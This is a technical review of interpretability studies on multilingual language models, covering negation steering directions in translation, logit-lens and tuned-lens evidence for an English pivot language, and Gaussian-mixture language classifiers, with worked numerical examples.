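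At both positions, probes in the middle layers perfectly classified new sentences in the language they were trained on. This task is easy because a single word determines the answer. Transfer to other languages is a harder test. For each model, Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer and position with the best within-language accuracy, then tested each language's probe in all four languages. Accuracy was high for most language pairs.

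Within-language accuracy is a poor way to choose a layer when many layers have perfect scores. Testing transfer at only one layer per model also doesn't show where in the network transfer begins and ends.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

At a given layer and position, the negation direction is the average difference between the two states in a pair:

d = (1/150) Σ (h_neg,i − h_pos,i)

Both sentences in a pair are in the same language, so the language's mean state cancels out. To steer the model, Nguyen and colleagues replaced each state h in the source sentence with

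h′ = h + αd

at one layer, leaving the instruction and the model's translation alone. A positive α should add negation, and a negative α should remove it. Steering involves no threshold, so an offset between languages can't spoil the result in the way it can spoil a probe's accuracy.

Setting α = 1 would move the average affirmative state to the average negated state. Nguyen and colleagues used 2, 4 and 6, which push states well beyond that point. In Gemma-3-4B, α = 2 was sometimes too weak. At layer 4, the English direction added negation to 9.2% of English sentences with α = 2, 96.9% with α = 4 and 67.3% with α = 6. The experiment therefore tests how the model responds to an exaggerated negation signal, which may differ from how it responds to an ordinary one.

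The models translated English sentences into Vietnamese and all other sentences into English. An output counted as flipped if it met four conditions:

1. It had the intended polarity, according to rules that look for negation markers.
2. It was in the requested language, according to fastText, with a confidence of at least 0.5.
3. It had between 2 and 200 words, and at least 30% of its tokens were distinct, which excludes most gibberish.
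4. It scored at least 30 out of 100 on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, against the model's own unsteered translation of the opposite sentence.

Sentences that the model already translated with the wrong polarity did not count. Human checkers agreed with these rules on 96.5% of 800 outputs from Gemma-3-4B, and in 27 of the 28 disagreements the rules were too strict.

Nguyen and colleagues chose one layer per model based on its English results, and the direction from the predicate worked best in all six models. They then chose α separately for each language. The table gives the percentage of test sentences in which a direction from the same language added negation, followed by the percentage in which it removed negation.

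| Language | Gemma-3-1B, layer 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 10 | Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | Qwen3-4B, layer 13 | Qwen3.5-9B, layer 9 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9 / 77.0 | 98.0 / 88.0 | 99.0 / 95.0 | 90.9 / 92.7 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 94.9 / 91.0 |
| Vietnamese | 65.0 / 81.8 | 83.0 / 95.9 | 93.0 / 97.0 | 78.0 / 95.9 | 97.0 / 93.9 | 86.0 / 74.5 |
| French | 82.0 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 94.0 | 84.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 98.0 | 95.0 / 98.0 | 87.0 / 95.0 |
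| Chinese | 85.0 / 95.5 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 98.0 / 96.9 | 97.0 / 95.7 | 99.0 / 94.5 | 95.0 / 95.8 |

As a control, they steered with random directions of the same length. These never added negation in the typical run, and they removed it in at most 8% of cases. Disturbing the states can make a model drop a "not" but rarely makes it add one, so adding negation is the stricter test. A random direction is still a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost perpendicular to anything the model represents. A direction for another property, such as tense, would better test whether the effect is specific to negation.

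### Transfer between languages

To test transfer, Nguyen and colleagues applied each language's direction to sentences in the other languages, keeping the α they had chosen for the direction's own language. No data from the other languages therefore influenced any setting for the English direction. Across the six models and four languages, the English direction added negation in 48 to 100% of cases and removed it in 77 to 99%. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, it succeeded at least 88% of the time in every language other than English.

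The French direction was less reliable. It added negation to only 45 to 81% of Vietnamese sentences, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed negation from 95% of French sentences but only 43% of English, 61% of Vietnamese and 49% of Chinese sentences. This may be because the direction comes from states that precede "pas", but that should affect removal in every model, and removal is poor mainly in Llama.

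The negation directions of different languages are only moderately similar, with pairwise cosine similarities from 0.48 to 0.82. These figures exclude one outlier dimension in each Gemma model. In Gemma-3-4B, that dimension accounted for about 90% of the direction's squared length and raised the average similarity from 0.64 to 0.96. Removing it hardly changed the steering results, so the higher figure would have greatly overstated how much of the representation of negation is shared.

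Strong steering helps explain why directions about 50 degrees apart still transfer. If the English and French directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.65, adding four times the English direction moves a French state along the French direction by 4 × 0.65 = 2.6 times its length. This is far more than the normal distance between affirmative and negated French sentences, so high flip rates require only partial alignment. Some of the misalignment may be noise, because each direction is an average over just 150 pairs and the sentences differ between languages. Comparing two English directions from separate halves of the data would show how much of it is noise.

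### Where steering works and where probes work

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the steering experiment at layers from 10% to 55% of the way through each model. Flip rates rose from the early to the middle layers and then fell. Across layers, the rates for directions from other languages closely followed those for directions from the same language. In most models, both rates stayed high over several layers, though less so in Llama.

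Probe accuracy stayed near its peak over a much wider range of layers, so it could not show on its own which of them allowed effective steering. Cross-language accuracy might be a better guide, since for the difficulty of maths problems it peaked much earlier in the network than same-language accuracy did. Testing this for negation would require a layer-by-layer curve for probe transfer, which the negation study lacks.

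The model may still use negation in later layers, despite the difference between the two ranges. Steering changes only the states of the source sentence, and by those layers the model may already have copied the information to the positions where it generates the translation. *How Language Models Compute Negation* describes such a sequence in Gemma-3 and Qwen3. When these models complete negated factual statements, they first combine the negation with the relation in the sentence, then pass the result to the final position in the middle-to-late layers. If translation works similarly, a probe on the source sentence could still detect negation in layers where steering those states no longer has much effect.

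The units of a sparse autoencoder, called features, each have their own direction. They provide a second example of information that can be decoded without giving control. In three of the models, Nguyen and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were in negated English sentences. They then steered with the top ten at each of a few promising layers, one feature at a time. All of these features respond to negation, but only a small fraction controlled it well.

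The best features worked about as well as the full direction. A single feature at layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B added or removed negation in at least 91% of cases in all four languages. It is active mainly on negation markers. It was active on "không" and "pas" in all 150 negated sentences in their languages, and on neither word in any affirmative sentence. Steering with it may therefore work much like inserting a "not" into the source sentence. Llama's best feature is active mainly on words in negated contexts and was weakest in Vietnamese, where it removed negation in only 57.1% of cases.

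### More languages and longer sentences

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the English direction, without further tuning, to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. They also tested it on 216 FLORES-200 sentences in the original four languages, which are longer and more varied than the earlier sentences. GPT-5.6-Luna, another OpenAI model, wrote the opposite-polarity version of each FLORES-200 sentence, so only one sentence in each pair is natural. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across languages.

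| Model | New languages, adding | New languages, removing | FLORES, adding | FLORES, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.0–100.0 | 93.9–99.0 | 91.2–95.4 | 99.0–99.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0–100.0 | 95.0–99.0 | 84.2–88.4 | 97.6–98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.6–97.9 | 88.0–94.9 | 58.4–85.6 | 65.0–94.9 |

The FLORES figures are probably a little too high, because a language model judged the outputs. Of 1,728 outputs from Gemma-3-4B, the judge accepted 106 that human evaluators rejected and rejected three that they accepted. By the human standard, the overall rate would be about six points lower. Llama's results show that success on short generated sentences doesn't guarantee success on longer ones.

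Every translation that Nguyen and colleagues describe steering was into or out of English. When they translated English sentences into Vietnamese, French and Chinese, the directions they extracted for the three targets were nearly identical, with cosines of about 0.99 or more. However, they translated sentences from other languages only into English, so the shared direction could still depend partly on English. Steering translations from French into Chinese would test this.

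The study covers only translation, and only verbs or other predicates negated by an explicit word. The models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling" instead of "not willing". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them, which hints that the direction also affects meaning. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* reports features in Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", which suggests that at least some models represent these forms together.

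Steering can show that a direction can control an output, but the model may also handle negation in other ways. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B use two mechanisms. Some attention heads suppress concepts related to the negated phrase, while other computations build a representation of the whole negative phrase. The second mechanism is more prominent. To test whether a model depends on the negation direction, researchers would need to ablate the direction and check whether the model then fails to translate negation. Subtracting it with α = −2 is a different intervention, because that pushes a typical negated state past the affirmative average.

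### An earlier report of weak sharing

Nguyen and colleagues contrast their results with those of *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), which they describe as finding weak sharing of negation features between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues studied many grammatical properties in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using up to 23 languages. For each property and language, they trained a probe on layer 16 and found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most affected the probe's output. They then measured how many of these features the languages shared. The overlap reached 50% for some properties and was similar in the two models, except for a few properties, including negation.

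Transfer can be strong even when overlap is low. Suppose two languages share only one of their top 32 features. Their overlap, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists, is 1/63, or 1.6%. If that one feature controls negation in both languages, steering with it can still work nearly every time. Brinkmann and colleagues measured how much of a whole set is shared, while Nguyen and colleagues searched for a single feature that works everywhere.

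The two studies also used different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best negation direction was at layer 10 and the best single feature at layer 13. Brinkmann and colleagues used layer 16 in their earlier study of a closely related Llama model. Their probes summed the states of all tokens in ordinary annotated sentences, which differ in many ways besides negation.

Brinkmann and colleagues also did not steer with negation features, since their translation experiments changed only tense, gender and number. They had selected features by their effect on a probe, and noticed that some features with a large effect on the probe had much less effect on the text the model generated. The overlap for negation may therefore partly reflect which features each language's probe used, including some that contribute little to the model's output.

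## Llama-2 and later models: what the logit lens shows layer by layer

Probes can identify the input language at almost every layer of a large model. Logit lens results seem to conflict with this, because in the middle layers of many models the lens favours English words even when the input and output are both in other languages. Many researchers and journalists already seemed to assume that such models use English as a pivot language before Wendler and colleagues tested the idea, and Wendler and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on it.

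### Prompts with one correct answer

Wendler and colleagues used three kinds of prompt, each with an obvious next word that belonged to only one language:

- **Translation:** four words with their translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate, such as "fleur" from French into Chinese.
- **Repetition:** the same layout in a single language, so the model only has to copy the last word.
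- **Cloze:** a sentence that describes a missing word, such as one about something people use to play soccer and basketball. Two solved examples come first.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" takes 139 Chinese words from Llama-2's vocabulary, each a single token with a single-token English translation. It translates them into German, French and Russian and drops any translation that could begin with the same token as the English word, which leaves 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

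At each layer, they applied the lens to the state of the last prompt token and computed

P(language) = Σ p(t | h), summed over all tokens t in Start(w)

where w is the correct answer in that language and Start(w) contains every token that could begin it. For "flower", the set includes the whole word and shorter pieces such as "f", "fl" and "flow". For "花", it also includes the character's first byte, because Llama-2 can spell out Chinese characters byte by byte.

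The result is the probability of one particular word, so the values for different languages needn't add up to 1. If the lens gives 0.6 to "flower", 0.1 to "花" and 0.3 to unrelated tokens, the English and Chinese values add up to 0.7. The measure can also overestimate a word's probability, because the token "f" could begin "fruit" as well as "flower", and 4,095 other characters have the same first byte as "花".

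### From no signal to English to the target language

In the translation and cloze tasks, all three sizes of Llama-2 showed the same pattern. Neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of the English word and jumped in the last five layers. The table shows the stages for translation into Chinese in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

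| Layers | Entropy of the lens's output | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads probability across tokens. An even spread over all 32,000 tokens would be about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to no prediction at all. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to two to four equally likely tokens. English therefore appears at the same point as the first definite prediction.

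*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall during translation from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The total probability of words that exist only in English, such as "the", was 0.012 at layer 16, reached 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens was at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. English was the input language in both cases, so it doesn't count as a pivot here.

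Wendler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using French, German and Russian as input languages for their main translation results, so the English that the lens showed couldn't have been copied from the input. The probability of the answer in the input language was zero throughout. When the model translated "fleur" to "花", for example, the lens showed "flower" but never "fleur".

The results were less uniform when the model only had to repeat a word. English still came first in most languages, though less clearly. In Chinese, however, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation is responsible, since all their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Their own test with Estonian casts doubt on this, because Estonian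 also overtook English in the middle layers on this task, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

### English words or concepts close to English

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's early layers combine pieces of words and build a better representation of the input. In the middle layers, the state represents a concept, which lies near the tokens that can express it in any language. English tokens lie closest because the training text was mostly English. The last layers then turn the concept into a word of the target language. On this account, English is a pivot in a "semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that Llama-2 translates its input into English and then works on the English text.

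The argument relies on token energy, which measures how strongly a state points towards token vectors in general. It is the root mean square cosine between the state and the rows of the unembedding matrix, divided by the root mean square cosine between pairs of rows. A value of 20% means the middle-layer state is only a fifth as similar to token vectors as they are to each other. Most of the state must therefore hold something other than the next token, such as the context or the language to produce.

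That doesn't rule out a literal English stage. A state that represented the English word "flower" along with plenty of other information would also have low token energy, and the lens would rank "flower" first under either account. Testing words that share an English translation might help distinguish the two accounts. For example, the French "banque" (a financial institution) and "rive" (the side of a river) can both become "bank". If the model kept only the English word, it would sometimes confuse them when translating into Chinese.

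Wendler and colleagues also plotted each state's path through the layers and found that it passed a cluster of English tokens before reaching the Chinese ones. They computed the plot's distances from the lens's probabilities, so the plot illustrates the earlier result but isn't independent evidence for it.

### What changes with more Japanese training data

If the English stage comes from English training text, training on a different mix of languages should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each. The last column gives the main languages in the logit lens output from the middle layers when the answer was in Japanese.

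| Model | Training text | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English and 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | mainly Japanese |

English was almost absent when LLM-jp repeated a Japanese word or filled in a missing one. A transformer therefore does not need an English stage to handle other languages.

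For this comparison, Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, because the first token can be the same in Japanese and Chinese. "Principle", for example, is "原則" in Japanese and "原则" in Chinese, which differ only in the second character. The researchers read the first token's probability at a given layer, added that token to the prompt, ran the model again and read the next token's probability at the same layer.

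This product tends to be higher for words with fewer tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5 and a three-token word 0.125. LLM-jp's vocabulary is three times as large as Llama-2's, and Llama-2 splits many Japanese characters into bytes, so part of the difference between their Japanese curves may come from tokenisation. The English curves are a better comparison, because common English words use few tokens in both vocabularies.

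Zhong and colleagues also tested French and Chinese. Officially, neither Swallow's later training nor LLM-jp's training included either language. In LLM-jp's intermediate layers, English was more probable than Japanese when the answer was French, and Japanese was more probable when it was Chinese. They conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target. Shared characters offer a simpler explanation for the Chinese result, since a state that moves towards the Chinese "原则" also makes the first character of the Japanese "原則" more likely. Swallow's translation results also don't fit the conclusion, because Japanese was more probable when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

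One of their examples suggests that the dominant language can also affect content. They asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts in. The correct answer is April, the fourth month, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", which would be right for American schools. "Nine" appeared at only one layer in Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp. This pattern is consistent with a bias in concepts, though one question can't establish it.

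### Aya-23 and other multilingual models

Aya-23 is a family of models that Cohere designed for 23 languages. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, had noticeable probability in layers 20 to 27. Llama-3.1-8B favoured English almost until the final layer, while the Chinese-adapted model favoured Chinese in most layers.

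English was still the strongest language in Aya's middle layers, so the results are less clear-cut than the abstract's contrast between Aya and models that rely on a single pivot. The main example also has English as its input language. Bayazit and colleagues repeated the first-token measurement on translations between non-English languages. English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. The effect of training data is therefore still present when English is not part of the task.

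These models differ in much more than their training languages. *OpenSeal* (2026) compares two more closely matched 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on multilingual text and one only on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). On a Chinese cloze task, both had an English phase around layer 24, and Chinese increasingly replaced English in later layers. English was generally less probable in the model trained on multilingual text, especially at layers 30 and 31.

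### Whole sentences and exam questions

Completing a prompt that has a single correct noun may not be typical of how a model writes. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the lens to every word that four models generated from open-ended prompts. When Llama-3.1-70B completed a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English equivalent for "du" or "le".

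The same difference between nouns or verbs and grammatical words appeared across 720 generated sentences per model, most clearly in Llama and Aya-23-35B. For Mandarin, the share of all words whose English equivalent appeared in at least one layer was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Gemma officially supports only English and Aya supports the most languages, which is consistent with training data affecting this share.

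These percentages are probably better for ranking models than as absolute rates. GPT-4o compared each generated word with a list of English words from the lens and accepted close synonyms. Under its instructions, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Because the list draws on dozens of layers, some matches will occur by chance. Looking for Spanish equivalents of the Dutch words in the same way would show how many matches are due to chance.

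Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. The researchers take this as evidence against a universal concept space, in which they argue vectors from every language would work equally well. But a model trained mostly on English might yield cleaner vectors from English text even if all languages shared the same concepts.

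They also suggest that the difference in tasks may partly explain their disagreement with Wendler and colleagues. A translation prompt concentrates probability on a single word, whereas an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways.

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., ICLR 2026) applied the logit lens to exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. At each layer, it took the top-ranked token for every position in the answer, joined the tokens into words and ran a language identifier on the words. The resulting values measure the language of whatever the lens produced, so they aren't comparable with the probability of a known answer.

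In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55, when the target language began to overtake it. In Bloom-7.1B, an older multilingual model, English stayed below 0.1. Tamo and colleagues describe three stages in both models: early layers bring languages into a shared space, middle layers do the task, and late layers determine the output language.

Neither curve is clear evidence for or against an English pivot. Qwen answered in the language of the question only 45% of the time, in an average that includes English questions, so the English in its middle layers was often the language it was about to write. In Bloom's first ten layers, the target language had a probability of 0.4 to 1 for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often returns the input token in Bloom's earlier layers, and while the model is generating an answer, that token is the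 previous word of the answer. The lens would therefore show the target language there even if it revealed nothing about the model's next word.

In the same study, the middle-layer states for translated prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between English and Spanish in Qwen. In Bloom, the similarities between English and the other languages were 0.97 to 0.99. Translations can therefore have similar states whether or not the logit lens decodes them as English, although part of the similarity could come from a component common to all states.

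### Why a probe and the lens can both be right

In Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and Lee's linear probe identified the input language with an average accuracy of 96.2% across layers, while Trinley and colleagues' logit lens favoured English in most layers. The two studies used different prompts, but their results would be compatible even if the prompts were the same.

A probe that separates French from English input computes w·h + b. The lens compares tokens. If h is a state from a French sentence about to continue with "fleur", the lens favours "flower" over "fleur" when

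log [p(flower | h) / p(fleur | h)] = (u(flower) − u(fleur)) · norm(h)

is above zero, where u(flower) and u(fleur) are rows of the unembedding matrix. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out. In Llama models, the normalisation divides h by its overall size and multiplies each number by a fixed weight. The sign of the comparison therefore still depends on a single fixed direction in h.

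This direction need not match w, because training the probe doesn't involve the unembedding matrix. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which is an angle of about 89 degrees.

In a three-dimensional example, suppose the first number in each state records the input language, the second how strongly the state represents the concept of a flower, and the third whether the model should produce French. The token vectors are

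- u(flower) = (0, 2, 0)
- u(fleur) = (0, 1, 1)
- u(table) = (0, 0, 0)

As Wendler and colleagues suppose, "flower" is more closely aligned with the concept than "fleur". The probe has weights w = (1, 0, 0) and bias b = 0, and a score above zero means French input. The table omits normalisation and uses a vocabulary of only these three words.

| State | Probe score | "flower" | "fleur" | "table" |
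|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, French input: (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Middle layer, French input: (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Middle layer, English input: (−3, 2, 0) | −3 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Late layer, French input: (3, 2, 3) | 3 | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.5% |

In the middle layer, the scores for the French input are 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 for "flower" and 2 for "fleur", so "flower" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The probe's direction is perpendicular to u(flower) − u(fleur) = (0, 1, −1). The probe identifies French at every layer, while the lens shows no preference at first, then favors English, then French. In the middle layer, the lens gives the same output for the French and English inputs, although the probe distinguishes them perfectly.

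A later layer may still use the first number to raise the third from 0 to 3, which makes "fleur" the top prediction. It's also possible that the model never uses the first number. Neither the probe nor the lens can show which happens.

### What the lens misses

Wendler and colleagues found that Llama-2's token vectors span the whole space, so every change to a hidden state changes some token's score under the logit lens. But the vectors are unevenly spread. Just over half of their principal components account for 80% of the variance, and a change along the remaining ones will usually have little effect on which token scores highest. A change that raises all the scores equally has no effect on the probabilities.

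Early layers are even harder to interpret. The 14 bits of entropy in the first half of Llama-2-70B mean that the lens can't produce a prediction there, but the hidden state may still encode a language. Linear probes identify the input language at layer 1 in other Llama models. Gurgurov and colleagues warn that the lens is poorly calibrated in early layers and use it only on the last ten. The late appearance of English therefore shows when the answer becomes readable as a token, but not when the model starts to represent it.

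Synonyms can make a language look weaker than it is. If a state gives a high probability to "blossom", the first-token measure for "flower" misses it, so a low English probability may reflect the choice of word. Trinley and colleagues added up the probabilities of synonyms to reduce this problem. Schut and colleagues had GPT-4o accept synonyms, which risks accepting too many words.

When a word consists of several tokens, its first token may reveal little about the word or its language. The problem is worst for languages with few tokens in the vocabulary, which also seem most likely to need a pivot. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens identifies the word better but lowers the score of words with many tokens. It also gives the model part of the answer, because the prompt already contains the earlier tokens when the model predicts each later one.

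Some tokens can't be assigned to a single language. Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) only distinguishes English from non-English tokens. This overlap also complicates the claims about Aya-23 and LLM-jp, where Japanese seemed to become active before the models produced a Chinese answer. Korean would be a better test, because its usual script shares no characters with Chinese.

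## The same hidden states read by three methods

Probe and lens experiments usually differ in their models, prompts and languages, and any of these differences could explain their conflicting results. Bayazit and colleagues ruled out these explanations by applying three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a classifier that compares each state with typical states from every language. The methods still gave different results for which language is dominant at a layer and the depth at which the dominant language changes.

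### Identifying a language in ordinary text

The study covers up to 12 models and 27 languages. Most have 7 to 9 billion parameters, but two are small GPT-2 models and one is the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The main comparisons use ordinary text: 882 questions from INCLUDE, a multilingual benchmark of regional knowledge, and sentences from PUD, a collection of translated news and Wikipedia sentences. The INCLUDE questions are in ten languages, none of them English. Bayazit and colleagues started at the middle of each prompt and combined the results for five token positions.

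Ordinary text rarely has a single correct next word, so the first-token measure from the translation experiments doesn't work here. Instead, the researchers used each lens to generate short continuations from an intermediate layer, then identified the language of the continuations automatically. In one version, they sampled five continuations and averaged the results. If each new token is added to the prompt for the next one, as in normal text generation, an English first token makes the following tokens more likely to be English, so a continuation could look more English than the state it came from.

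Bayazit and colleagues identified the language with a classifier called GlotLID. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the classifier covers 1,665 languages, but lists closely related languages and noisy text among the difficulties of the task. A lens's output in early layers can be very noisy. Bayazit and colleagues also rescaled GlotLID's scores to make the candidate languages' probabilities add up to 1, so even gibberish gets a distribution over real languages.

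### One Gaussian per language

The third method is a Gaussian mixture, which Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, had introduced for this purpose. It describes the states of each language by a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread. Bayazit and colleagues built one mixture per layer:

1. They collected token states from at most 100 prompts per language.
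2. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these states vary most, and kept just enough directions to account for 98% of the variance.
3. For each language, they computed the mean and variance along every direction they had kept.
4. For a new state z, expressed in those directions, they computed the probability of each language L:

p(L | z) = N(z; μ_L, C_L) / [sum of N(z; μ_K, C_K) over all candidate languages K]

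Here N is the Gaussian density, and μ_L and C_L are the mean and covariance matrix for language L. All languages have the same prior probability.

The mixture is therefore a language-identity classifier, as a linear probe is. The difference between them depends on the covariances. With a single direction and two languages, English (E) and French (F), the mixture favours French when

log [p(F | z) / p(E | z)] = log(σ_E/σ_F) + (z − μ_E)²/(2σ_E²) − (z − μ_F)²/(2σ_F²)

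is above zero, where σ is the standard deviation. If both languages have the same σ, the z² terms cancel and leave

z(μ_F − μ_E)/σ² + (μ_E² − μ_F²)/(2σ²)

which has the form wz + b. The same happens with many directions if all languages share one covariance matrix. The mixture then has linear boundaries and gives probabilities by the same formula as a linear probe. The only difference is that its weights come from means and variances, whereas training chooses a probe's weights to separate the labels.

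If the covariances differ, the squared terms remain and the boundaries are quadratic. Suppose both languages have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in English and 3 in French. The mixture then assigns states between −1.57 and 1.57 to English and all others to French. A linear probe has only one threshold along this direction, so it can't separate the middle from both ends. A mixture can therefore sometimes identify languages even after centring has made their means equal.

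According to their appendix, Bayazit and colleagues fitted a separate diagonal covariance matrix for each language, so their boundaries are generally quadratic. A diagonal matrix ignores correlations between directions within a language. Shani and Basirat used full covariance matrices, which include those correlations but require far more data. With 1,000 directions, a diagonal matrix has 1,000 values to estimate and a full one has 500,500.

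The mixture can do worse than a linear probe, despite its quadratic boundaries, because the second step can discard the information that separates languages. Suppose a state has three numbers. The first two have a variance of 100 each and the same distribution in both languages. The third is 1 for every French state and −1 for every English one, so its variance is 1 if the two languages are equally common. The first two numbers account for 200/201, or 99.5%, of the variance, so the 98% rule drops the third. A linear probe on the full state is always right, while the mixture gives each language a probability of 50%.

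### Entropy, dominance, pivot rate and agreement

Each method produces a distribution q over the candidate languages for every prompt and layer. Bayazit and colleagues summarise these distributions with four measures. Entropy, −Σ q(L) log q(L), is high when the probability is spread over many languages. Dominance is the probability of the top-ranked language. The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top-ranked language differs from the language of the task, which for ordinary text is the language of the prompt. Agreement is the share of prompts for which two methods have the same top-ranked language.

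The following invented results are for one layer and one French prompt, with three candidate languages.

| Method | English | French | Turkish | Entropy | Dominance | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits | 0.60 | yes, to English |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.54 bits | 0.45 | no |

The entropy for the lens is 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.10 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits. The maximum for three languages is 1.58 bits, so the mixture is close to uniform. The top languages differ, so this prompt counts as a disagreement.

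Entropy can be high even when no single state mixes languages. If three of the five sampled continuations are clearly English and two are clearly French, the average is 0.6 English and 0.4 French, although no continuation is mixed. The same can happen when the mixture assigns neighbouring tokens to different languages. Agreement depends only on the top language, so distributions of (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) and (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) count as a disagreement even though they are almost identical.

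### More English under the logit lens, earlier mixing under the mixture

The logit lens gave English more probability on ordinary text than on translation prompts. The measure may explain part of the difference, because on translation prompts Bayazit and colleagues compared only the translations of one word, whereas in free continuations any English word counts.

The tuned lens shifted probability from English to the prompt's language. The mixture also assigned less probability to English and more to the prompt's language than the logit lens did. The gap was widest between half and three quarters of the way through the models, and especially clear in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. In Apertus-8B, one of the most multilingual models in the study, both the logit lens and the mixture assigned little probability to English in late layers. Bayazit and colleagues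 present most of these results as plots, without exact values.

Under the mixture, languages began to mix much closer to the input than the lens results suggest, but the curves differed between models. The second column gives accuracy on INCLUDE, which Bayazit and colleagues used to rank the models' multilingual ability.

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Dominance under the mixture | Pivots under the mixture |
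|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | drops sharply near the start, then recovers in middle to late layers | to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | high in nearly every layer | few confident ones on PUD sentences |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | drops sharply near the start, then recovers in middle to late layers | a temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | low until a rise in late layers | almost all to languages other than English |

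Multilingual ability alone can't explain these curves. Llama-2 and OLMo-2 have the lowest accuracy of the four, but dominance drops sharply in one and barely changes in the other. Under the lenses, most of the change occurs later in all the models.

Shani and Basirat had already found that nine languages mixed in the middle layers of two smaller models, mGPT and BLOOM-1.7B, which have 24 layers each. The languages overlapped most in layers 3 to 14 of mGPT and 5 to 18 of BLOOM. They found no sign of an English pivot. Hindi attracted slightly more tokens from the other languages than English did, and Shani and Basirat had no clear explanation for this.

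### How the tuned lens can move the final language to earlier layers

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens to match the model's final output, so when a French text continues in French, training rewards any map that turns the intermediate state into a French prediction, whichever language that state favoured. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because of this risk.

The earlier flower example shows how the map can do this. The three numbers in that example stood for the input language, the concept of a flower and whether to produce French. A map that adds the first number to the third turns the middle-layer state for French input into the late-layer state, (3, 2, 3).

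| Middle-layer state | Top word, logit lens | State after the map | Top word, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| French input: (3, 2, 0) | "flower", 86.7% | (3, 2, 3) | "fleur", 72.7% |
| English input: (−3, 2, 0) | "flower", 86.7% | (−3, 2, −3) | "flower", 97.6% |

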